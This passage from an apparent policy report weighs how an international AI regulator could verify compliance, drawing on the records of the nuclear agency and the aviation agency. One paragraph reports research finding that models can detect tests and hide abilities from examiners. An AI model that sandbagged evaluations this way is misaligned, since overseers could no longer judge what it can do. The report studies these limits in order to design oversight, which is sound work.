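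People who use a model through its developer's servers leave records there. Inspectors could sample those records with the hashing method or ask the developer to show that it had applied the required safeguards. Once the developer publishes the weights, these checks cover only people who keep using its servers.

### Why a failed test does not prove a model safe

Suppose the rules forbid the release of any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If a model does so in a test, inspectors know that the ban applies, but a failure to do so is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

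Part of the problem is chance. By the same arithmetic as the chip count, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 300 attempts in a row. Someone who tried a thousand times could expect about ten successes. More attempts would let the inspectors rule out lower success rates, but no number of attempts could show that the rate is zero.

The result also depends on how the inspectors test the model. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), models that fail a plain test often succeed when testers give them tools and better instructions. Someone may find the right combination a month after release. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's test result as a lower bound on what its model can do.

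Recent models can also detect tests and adjust their behaviour, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which holds that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve the problem. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that if a model can draw every distinction its examiner can, it can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability being tested. Pressing the model harder doesn't help, although a more perceptive examiner might. An inspector who concludes from behaviour alone that a model cannot do something is therefore assuming that the model cooperated.

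Inspectors cannot certify that a model lacks an ability, because their tests may miss it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden capability exists. A regulator can still require specified tests, with a stated amount of effort, and forbid release if the model shows the ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that developers disclose their test conditions and that outsiders test models as well. It says testing is especially needed before developers publish weights. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a ceiling on compute, partly because tests for known dangers miss unknown ones.

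### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

An inspector free to copy everything in the example data centre could leave with a copy of the model. The weights, code and training data are among the company's most valuable secrets, and its customers' requests are private. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns chips much less sensitive than information about how the chips are used. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Companies and governments are therefore likely to accept a chip count more readily than a check on training.

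One remedy is a *trusted cluster*, a small set of computers in a building that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and operate the machines, while the company controls what leaves the building. The company loads its model, the inspectors run the agreed tests, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out. Secure hardware called trusted execution environments could do the same job without a special building. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests on such hardware with Anthropic and the privacy-technology organisation OpenMined.

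Both sides have to trust the sealed hardware, however, and its record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Chinese and American inspectors might also suspect planted flaws in chips from the other's country. The network device that Cankaya and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it contains no processor that both sides must trust. An optical splitter lets the company see everything that goes to the inspectors, so it can check that they receive only hashes.

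Greater secrecy still weakens an inspection. Inspectors who see only "pass" or "fail" cannot follow up on something odd, but each intermediate result they see reveals a little more about the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually investigate freely and then have their memories erased. They do not know when such auditors would be reliable enough, and a government would also have to believe the erasure had worked.

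State secrecy is harder to accommodate than commercial secrecy because a defence ministry may want to hide that a model exists at all, not just how it works. Encryption can keep a model's contents from an inspector inside the data centre, but the inspector still has to know about the building and have permission to enter. Some proposed mechanisms would provoke stronger objections. The taxonomy reports that even the designers of the guard processor think fully automatic checks on chips are unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see them as violating their sovereignty. Better technology could therefore open commercial data centres to inspection but leave military ones closed, which may be why Trager and colleagues exempted military AI from their design.

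### What inspectors could and could not check

The table sorts the main activities by layer of diffusion. The placements are inferences from the studies and maturity ratings above and assume that inspectors have a legal right of entry.

| Layer | Checkable with existing methods | Checkable only if new tools work | Largely uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Records that a company chooses or is obliged to show of how people use models on its servers | Whether those records are complete, without reading customers' messages | What people do with downloaded models on private machines |
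| Possession | Whether a published model shows a dangerous ability in a test | Whether an unpublished frontier model passes agreed tests, without exposing its weights | Who holds copies of a published model; whether any model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Production | The number of chips at a declared data centre; most undeclared sites above about 10,000 chips, unless someone conceals them | Whether a large training run took place as declared; whether declared chips did other large-scale work | Small fine-tuning runs on private machines; most hidden sites with 1,000 chips or fewer |

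## What the nuclear agency's record shows

Good inspection methods do little unless governments let inspectors in and act on what they find. The IAEA has faced both problems for more than sixty years, with a technology that had begun to spread before anyone regulated it.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international ownership of nuclear technology. A new authority would control uranium from the mine onwards and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, so no country could legally run a plant that made bomb material. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. Baruch also wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing punishments for violators.

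The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and refused to give up its own veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, several of which discuss this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Moscow had reason to see it that way, since the Soviet Union would have had to abandon its bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs.

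In 1946 only the United States could make an atomic bomb, but the knowledge was already spreading. Physicists had published the discovery of fission in 1939, the American government had released a general account of its bomb project in 1945, and Soviet spies had supplied much of the rest. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The most ambitious plan for a global regulator failed when nuclear capability was about as concentrated as it could be, which weakens the argument that a global AI regulator is likely because there are few frontier developers.

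Britain tested a bomb in 1952. The next year, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology, and the United States later signed cooperation agreements with dozens of countries and helped many of them build research reactors. When the IAEA began work in 1957, its founders gave it the job of both spreading and monitoring the technology. Its Statute, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), directs it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance serves no military purpose. The Statute also includes a small part of Baruch's idea, since it allows members to hand fissionable material to the agency, which can store it, guard it and pass it on to other members. Members have made very little use of this provision.

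At first the agency inspected only the projects it had assisted and whatever else governments asked it to inspect. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, but knowledge of how to design one had spread much further. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few newly qualified physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and they produced a credible design. So by the time governments finished negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, it could fairly be said of nuclear weapons that "the knowledge is already out there", although plutonium and highly enriched uranium were still very hard to make.

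The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of all its nuclear material. In return, it keeps the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. They doubt a similar agreement on AI is likely until the leading powers see a comparable benefit in restraint.

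### How nuclear safeguards work

*Nuclear safeguards* are the accounting, inspection and monitoring the agency uses to try to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The basic unit is the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount that might be enough to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least a fifth uranium-235). Diverted highly enriched uranium could quickly be made into a weapon, so the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

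The process starts with a declaration. The government tells the agency which nuclear facilities it has, how they are designed and how much material each contains, and it keeps this information up to date. Accountants then calculate, for each facility and period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300, ships 280 and measures 518 at the end, two kilograms are missing. Someone may have taken them, or the scales and laboratory tests may have been slightly off. In a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Nuclear accounting therefore has margins of error, as compute accounting would, and the agency makes up for them with seals, cameras and frequent visits.

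Inspectors compare the records with what they find, and laboratories test their samples. The agency doesn't inspect every country equally often. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that analysts estimate how long a state would need to complete each possible route to a bomb, and that the agency focuses most on the shortest routes, especially those that use the most sensitive material.

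The inspectors report through the Director General to a Board of Governors of 35 countries, whose membership favours those with the most advanced nuclear technology. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority can find a state in non-compliance. The Board can demand that the state correct the violation, withdraw the agency's assistance, and refer the case to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto.

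Until the 1990s inspectors mainly checked what governments had declared. In 1997 the Board approved a model *Additional Protocol*, under which a state also reports on activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium). The state must admit inspectors at short notice to places where it has declared no nuclear material, and they can take samples from the surroundings. These powers let the agency look for secret work as well as check that declared material is still in place.

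The IAEA has about 180 member states. By mid-2025 it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, some of them outside its membership, and Additional Protocols with 144. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. It is slow to draw strong conclusions. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted in June 2026 that the agency had concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, and was still evaluating another 63 with an Additional Protocol. The agency's regular budget is somewhat over €400 million a year, about what it costs to develop one leading AI system from scratch, and more than a third of it goes to verification.

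### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today: the five the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. South Africa built six bombs while outside the treaty, dismantled them, joined in 1991 and let the agency verify the dismantlement. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

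North Korea is the only country to have built a bomb after joining the treaty, a remarkable result by the expectations of the 1960s. But the treaty did not bind the three countries that stayed outside it, and all three now have nuclear weapons. A few countries refusing to join would do more damage to an AI regulator if a dangerous model could spread from any one of them as a file.

### What inspectors found and what governments did

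Iraq shows how little the original inspections could detect. It had joined the treaty, and during the 1980s the agency reported nothing wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with sweeping powers from the Security Council discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, partly at a research centre that the agency visited regularly. The earlier inspectors had checked only the material and buildings that Iraq declared. The agency then dismantled the programme, which was possible because Iraq had just lost a war. In early 2003 it reported finding no evidence that the programme had been revived. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and the agency turned out to be right.

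The inspectors did very well in North Korea. Within months of their first visits in 1992, laboratory samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites, and in 1993 the agency's Board reported it to the Security Council. The United States negotiated a freeze the following year, and inspectors monitored it until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled them, withdrew from the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Late detection can't be blamed for this outcome, because the Board had reported North Korea thirteen years before the test.

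In Syria, by contrast, the military response came before the agency knew of any problem. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert. Inspectors visited the ruins in 2008, and by 2011 the agency had concluded that the building was very likely an undeclared nuclear reactor. The Board referred Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Inspection efforts there resumed only recently, according to UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025).

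Iran has tested every part of the system. An exile group exposed a secret enrichment plant in 2002, inspectors investigated, and the agency's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) credits the sanctions that followed with bringing Iran to the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran accepted extensive inspections and limits on its programme, and other countries lifted sanctions. The Security Council also gave the inspectors' findings automatic legal effect. Its resolution (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) ended the earlier sanctions resolutions as soon as the Council received the agency's report on Iran's first steps.

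The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran later exceeded them, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In May 2025 the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported that Iran had given no credible explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places, which it linked to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

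The attacks destroyed much of what the agency knew about Iran as well as much of Iran's equipment. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. At 60% this stock contains about

0.6 × 440.9 ≈ 265 kilograms of uranium-235,

or more than ten significant quantities. No inspector has seen it since June 2025. A year later the IAEA (2026) acknowledged that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that seals, cameras and regular visits provide.

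Inspectors returned to Iran for a while. The IAEA (2025) reported in November 2025 that, after a new agreement that September, they had visited many of the undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against it. When the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, the agency stopped all its field work there. Since then it has reported inspections only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, whose reactor runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first attacks. The agency had planned to inspect it on the day the bombing started, and still does not know exactly where it is.

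Iran's reasons for refusing access would also occur to a government with a secret AI project. Iran argues that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). It has also pressed the agency to keep information about its programme confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for such information. A list of data centres and their chips would similarly be useful both to a treaty inspector and to an air force choosing targets.

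The agency's members have so far responded mostly with resolutions and statements. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to restate its finding of Iranian non-compliance. Russia, China and Niger voted against (Dawn, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*, 2026). The resolution put off deciding when to send a new report to the Security Council (IAEA, 2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). A few days later an Iranian committee chairman told RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, that parliament had prepared several bills to leave the NPT and was waiting for the leadership to decide.

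Brundage points out that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings about Iran in 2025, yet Iran was bombed anyway. He thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived. Inspectors can measure enrichment much better than they can establish whether a government has decided to build a weapon, a question on which the United States and Israel apparently disagreed. He expects a similar "last mile" problem with AI. An agency could keep track of the ten largest data centres but would have much more trouble finding out whether a company had secretly switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

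### How much credit the agency deserves

Many countries that could have built a bomb had other reasons not to. Japan and West Germany had the industry for it, but they also had American protection. When South Korea and Taiwan began working towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s, heavy American pressure persuaded them to stop. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing on stricter conditions for their sales. Many other governments never wanted the bomb, or decided that it would cost too much.

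No one can say how many nuclear states there would be without the agency. Hatz relays two warnings about this kind of reasoning. Ord cautions that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution that nuclear weapons are a single case. The agency was also often late to discover secret nuclear work. In Iraq, Syria and Iran, though not in North Korea, inspectors confirmed the work only after a war or outside intelligence had exposed it.

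The agency's main contribution has been credible information, which its members could hardly have supplied themselves. Exporters made its inspections a condition of sale, which was possible only because buyers and sellers both accepted the inspectors. A country that suspected its neighbour could wait for a report instead of assuming the worst. American intelligence could not have replaced the inspections, because countries hostile to the United States would not have believed it. Stopping a determined government, however, has always required pressure from other governments.

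The record of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suggests that more intrusive inspections would not change this. Wasil notes that it can send inspectors to a member state at 12 hours' notice. It found Syria in violation and suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia blocked stronger penalties in the Security Council. Neither this organisation nor the nuclear agency can shut violators out of a market, as aviation regulators can.

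### Which parts of the bargain suit AI

The nuclear bargain imposes unequal obligations. The five recognised nuclear powers open only selected facilities to the agency, as Nuclear Engineering International reports, while other members of the treaty must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. India has always called this discriminatory, but most countries tolerated it because they had no bombs to give up and did not want their neighbours to have any.

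An AI agency could not copy this arrangement. The NPT concentrates inspection on countries without nuclear weapons, but the most dangerous AI models are likely to appear first in the United States and China. If those two had the privileges of nuclear-weapon states, inspectors would mostly work in countries with no frontier developers. They might detect a newcomer, but they would miss the companies that most advocates of a global regulator want to supervise. Exempting the two leaders would also make the agency look like the Baruch Plan to other countries, and Boudreaux and colleagues warn against proposals that lock in one country's technological lead.

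Offering benefits in return for restraint suits AI better. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals Hatz reviews, is named after Eisenhower's programme. Under the proposal, member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and restrict essential supplies to countries that do not take part. The offer would have to be generous, because a government that can download a model only months behind the frontier has less reason to accept inspectors than a government that wanted a reactor in 1960 did. It could also be safer than the nuclear version, because a company that provides a model through its own servers can cut off a customer within a day, whereas India kept its Canadian reactor after its nuclear test.

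Wasil and several works in Hatz's review also object that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Even with that agreement, eleven years passed between Baruch's speech and the agency's founding, another eleven before the NPT, and 29 more before the Additional Protocol. Training is getting cheaper fast enough that a training threshold could lose its value in a fraction of that time.

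Wasil does not think an AI agreement has to last forever. He expects compliance to rise and fall with politics, and argues that the aim should be to gain time for research on controlling advanced AI. By that standard the Iranian deal achieved something, since inspectors could watch Iran's programme closely for several years. The deal would be a poor precedent for an agreement that had to hold without interruption.

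Hatz finds the comparison useful despite the many differences between the two technologies. We can learn even from a policy that worked for uranium but would fail for AI, and the Baruch Plan at least shows that governments once seriously discussed international control of a technology. These are fair reasons to study the history, but much weaker reasons to copy the institution.

### Can chips replace uranium?

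Safeguards work because a bomb needs a material that is scarce, physical and difficult to make. Advanced AI chips are the obvious counterpart, and in some ways they are easier to control. Brundage argues that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there are nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC and one ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Chips also go out of date within a few years, whereas plutonium remains usable for far longer than any treaty is likely to last, so a country that has obtained enough of it can ignore its former suppliers.

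Inspectors can learn a great deal about what a plant is for by testing a uranium sample in a laboratory. The fuel at Bushehr is 4.5% uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Testing a chip doesn't show what it is used for. Restrictions on highly enriched uranium also did fairly little economic harm because it has few civilian uses, whereas almost every large company wants advanced chips.

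The significant quantity has also stayed useful for decades, because the amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics. The number of chips in a training run depends on algorithms, which keep improving. If the 25-kilogram figure had shrunk threefold each year, as the compute needed for a given AI capability may be doing, it would have fallen after four years to

25 / 3⁴ ≈ 0.3 kilograms.

No inspectorate could account for small amounts of uranium at every plant in the world, and an AI agency would face an equivalent task.

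The finished products differ even more. Each additional bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, so controls on material also limit the size of an arsenal. Controls on chips don't limit how many times a finished model can be copied. Sastry and colleagues, who make the case for governing AI through compute that Hatz discusses, acknowledge that releasing a model's weights is unlike anything in the nuclear field and could undermine controls on hardware.

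An agency can therefore track chips as the IAEA tracks fissile material, but only to limit who trains frontier models, and only while that training takes thousands of chips. It would start with a worse inventory than the IAEA has in Iran. The uranium missing there would be enough for about ten bombs. By the median estimate, the chips already smuggled into China would be enough for about twenty large training runs, and their owners could then reuse them for more.

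## What the aviation agency's record shows

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a better test than the nuclear agency of whether states can agree on common rules for a technology after it has spread almost everywhere. Nearly every country already has airports and airlines, and ICAO's 193 member states want more flights, provided that aircraft from one country can land safely in another. ICAO has never had to stop a technology from spreading further, as nuclear inspectors try to do.

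### The Chicago Convention

According to the United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948), delegates negotiated ICAO's founding treaty, usually called the Chicago Convention, between 1 November and 7 December 1944, and it came into force in April 1947 after 26 states had ratified it. Trager and colleagues, who partly model their proposed AI organisation on ICAO, hope that governments could agree on the new organisation's structure within six months of a summit. The Chicago talks took five weeks, which makes this look more plausible, although the delegates could build on aviation treaties from 1919 and 1928.

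Under the Convention, every state has sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, and no scheduled airline may fly there without its permission. A government that considers a foreign airline unsafe can therefore refuse to let it in, and doesn't need to punish it.

ICAO writes minimum standards in areas such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and air traffic control. It keeps them in annexes, which it can change without a new treaty. The Council, ICAO's governing body, adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard then takes effect, usually after a few months, unless a majority of all ICAO members object. The Council now has 36 members, so 24 governments can adopt a standard, and 97 of the 193 ICAO members would have to object to stop it.

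Governments can accept ICAO's standards because the standards bind them only loosely. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or prefers a different rule, may depart from it if it notifies ICAO of the difference. Panama went further when it signed the Convention and recorded its view that the technical annexes were only recommendations.

States may legally opt out of ICAO's standards, but Article 33 gives them a reason not to opt out of them all. The country that registers an aircraft certifies that it is airworthy and licenses its crew. Other members must recognise these certificates and licences if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. A Kenyan airline can therefore fly to Paris on Kenyan certificates, without French officials examining each aircraft. If Kenya lowered its requirements below the minimum, France and other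 members could reject the certificates, and Kenyan airlines could lose their foreign routes.

ICAO does not license airlines, pilots or aircraft. National authorities do this because they have the inspectors and the legal powers, and because few governments would let foreign officials decide whether their airlines may fly. National authorities also decide when to ground an aircraft. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019. The European Union did so on 12 March, and the United States, which had certified the aircraft, on 13 March.

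The 737 MAX also exposed a danger in recognising other countries' certificates. Foreign authorities had relied heavily on American certification, and the American authority had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. If one government certified an AI model for the whole world, its certification could fail in the same way, especially if that government depended on the developer for expertise.

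ICAO has a few penalties of its own. If an airline defies a final ruling by the Council, members must close their airspace to it. A state that defies a ruling loses its vote. The Council must also report breaches of the Convention to the other members, but the members decide how to respond to most breaches.

### Auditing governments

For its first half-century ICAO had no regular way to check whether its members applied the standards. The United States began assessing other countries' aviation authorities in 1992, and ICAO started its own audit programme in 1999, after accidents had increased. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* explains how the audits work. The auditors examine the government and not its airlines, using a list of 790 questions in the edition that applied through 2024. They ask, for example, whether the aviation law gives inspectors access to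 aircraft, and whether the authority has enough qualified staff. If the government cannot produce sufficient evidence, the auditors mark the question "not satisfactory". The state's score, called *effective implementation*, is

100 × satisfactory questions / applicable questions.

The average score rose from 62.47% at the end of 2014 to 68.67% at the end of 2024. ICAO reported 69% for 2025. A country with the 2024 average would have failed about 250 of the 790 questions if all of them applied to it.

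Scores vary widely, even within one continent. AFRAA's *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026), from the African airlines' association, gives an African average of 62.2% and a score of 93.78% for Côte d'Ivoire. Three African states had a "significant safety concern", ICAO's most serious finding, meaning a government is letting someone operate without meeting the minimum standards. Low scores can improve. *Nigeria Records Improved Aviation Safety Performance* (Izuora, 2026) reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026. By the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited six of its members, including Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen.

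Governments do better at writing rules than at acting on them. In 2024 they scored 78.3% on average for their aviation laws but 57.1% for resolving safety problems. In West and Central Africa the two figures were 82.6% and 35.7%. Over the previous decade, the average score for laws, regulations, institutions, staff and technical guidance rose by 9.6 points, while the score for resolving problems rose by 2. Governments seem to improve first what they can most easily show to an auditor, and they might do the same under a certification scheme for AI.

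Audit results also go out of date. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same countries, it found that scores had risen in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fallen in 39, by an average of 15. According to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the programme carried out only 20 activities in 2025, and seven others were postponed. At that rate, ICAO would take almost ten years to reach every member once. An AI regulator working at the same pace would have some national assessments from 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. The head of ICAO's programme wants to explore time limits on old results.

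ICAO's online tool *Safety Audit Results* lets users compare countries' scores, but the Chicago Convention sets no penalty for a low score. Pressure to improve has to come from other member countries, and those with the most to offer foreign airlines can apply the most pressure.

### How the United States put pressure on Mexico

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or sell tickets jointly with American airlines. It measures them against ICAO's standards, not its own regulations, and puts each country in Category 1 or Category 2. Category 2, the lower rating, means that a country's laws are inadequate or that its aviation authority falls short in areas such as trained staff or inspection procedures. The rating applies to the government and does not mean that any particular airline is unsafe. *Federal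 Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021) reports that the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 after a review that lasted from October 2020 to February 2021.

The downgrade nevertheless hurt Mexican airlines. They could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add services or routes. According to AirInsight, they also could not use aircraft delivered after the downgrade on American routes. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican carriers' flights under their own flight numbers. AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico's Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021) reported that Delta would have to remove its code from Aeromexico's flights, although Aeromexico could still put its code on Delta's. The Mexican airlines' American competitors could add as many flights as they liked as travel recovered from the pandemic.

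Mexican airlines lost about five percentage points of the market between Mexico and the United States. Argus Media's *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) puts their share at 32% before the downgrade and about 27% in the first half of 2023. Mexico-Now's *Mexican airlines recover market share against U.S. airlines* gives lower figures but a similar loss, from 26.5% in May 2021 to 21% in March 2022. The pandemic also disrupted the market, so the downgrade may not explain the whole loss.

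Mexico amended its aviation law, and the FAA repeatedly sent experts to help the country's aviation authority correct the problems. FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) announced the return to Category 1 on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade. Airlines responded quickly, and Volaris told its shareholders that it had moved aircraft capacity to the American market. Mexico's transport minister expected at least 55 new routes and about 500 more flights a week, according to Mexico News Daily's *3 things you need to know about new Mexico-US flights*.

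ICAO had written the standards, but the United States imposed the penalty. This helped because Washington could hold Mexico to rules that Mexico had already accepted. The penalty was also moderate, since freezing new routes harmed American travellers much less than banning Mexican airlines would have. That made it easier to keep in place for more than two years.

An AI regulator might not have that long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls over 28 months to

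1 / 3^(28/12) ≈ 1/13

of its original level. A developer that needed 10,000 chips when its government failed an audit would need fewer than 800 by the time the government passed.

### The European list of banned airlines

The European Union can impose a harsher penalty. Since 2006 the European Commission has kept a list of airlines that may not fly to the EU. It can ban a single airline, or every airline a government has certified if it judges that the government cannot supervise them properly.

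In 2007, after a series of crashes, the Commission banned all Indonesian airlines. It readmitted the national carrier, Garuda, and three others in 2009, and the last of the remaining Indonesian airlines in 2018. Readmitting airlines individually gave each one a reason to improve without waiting for the government. A single rating for the whole country does not provide that incentive. A certification scheme for AI could make a similar exception for a careful developer in a badly regulated country, if someone outside the country could inspect that developer.

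A European ban does little direct harm to an airline that flies only within its own country. The damage to its reputation may still matter, because travellers and tour operators outside Europe can also consult the list of banned airlines.

### Whether audits have made flying safer

Flying is very safe, but a single year's figures can mislead. ICAO counted 85 accidents on about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures, down from 2.6 in 2024. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. Accidents had risen from 66 in 2023 to 95 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025).

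Much of this variation could be chance. If accidents are rare and independent, the number in any one year will usually differ from the average by about the square root of the average, so with an average of nine fatal accidents a year, six or twelve would be unremarkable. The result also depends on what counts as an accident. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, uses different definitions and found that fatal accidents rose from seven to eight in 2025.

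Aviation safety has undoubtedly improved over the long term, but it is unclear how much the audits contributed. ICAO's audit report compares the actual number of fatal accidents since 1975 with the number projected from the lowest accident rate of the years 1975 to 1999. The actual number has fallen, while the projected number has risen with traffic. ICAO credits the audits together with better technology and other safety measures, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. It in effect assumes that the accident rate would have stopped improving in 1999 if nothing else had changed, although manufacturers were already installing better equipment to warn pilots of high ground and other aircraft.

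Audits of individual airlines seem to offer stronger evidence. *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 3.09 for non-members. IATA requires its members to pass a safety audit, but they also include many of the world's largest and richest airlines, which would probably have fewer accidents even without one.

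A better study would compare countries before and after an audit or a downgrade with similar countries that had neither. Even that might be inconclusive, because most countries have no fatal accidents in a typical year. There is fairly good evidence, including from Mexico and Nigeria, that outside pressure changes what governments do. These changes plausibly prevent crashes, but that is much harder to demonstrate.

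### Slow rules, exempt aircraft and defiant states

ICAO can take years to respond to an obvious problem. After Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, ICAO took until November 2015 to adopt a standard requiring airlines to track their aircraft at least every 15 minutes over the oceans. The standard did not apply until November 2018. Changing the treaty takes even longer, because members have to ratify each amendment. A protocol adding an official Russian text was signed in 1977 and came into force in 1999, according to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000).

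Many governments also fail to report where their rules differ from ICAO's. Only a little over 60% of audited states had an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO of them, and 80% had difficulty identifying the significant ones and publishing them in their official guides for pilots. A country that has reported no differences may be following every standard, or it may not have checked.

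The Convention also exempts state aircraft, which include those used by armed forces, customs services and police. Governments promise only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for state aircraft. In January 2025 an American army helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and three soldiers. The crash was a domestic matter, but it shows how exempt aircraft can endanger regulated ones. The exemption for military AI in Trager and colleagues' scheme would leave a larger gap, because a defence ministry could own the most dangerous model in the world.

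ICAO is weakest when a government breaks the rules on purpose. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, members agreed on an explicit ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, which took effect in 1998. In 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. ICAO's Council ruled in May 2025 that Russia had failed to meet its obligations, and Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice.

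Individual members can act much faster than ICAO. In May 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat to force down a Ryanair flight and arrested a journalist on board. The EU closed its airspace to Belarusian airlines within two weeks. ICAO's Council did not condemn the Belarusian government's conduct until July 2022.

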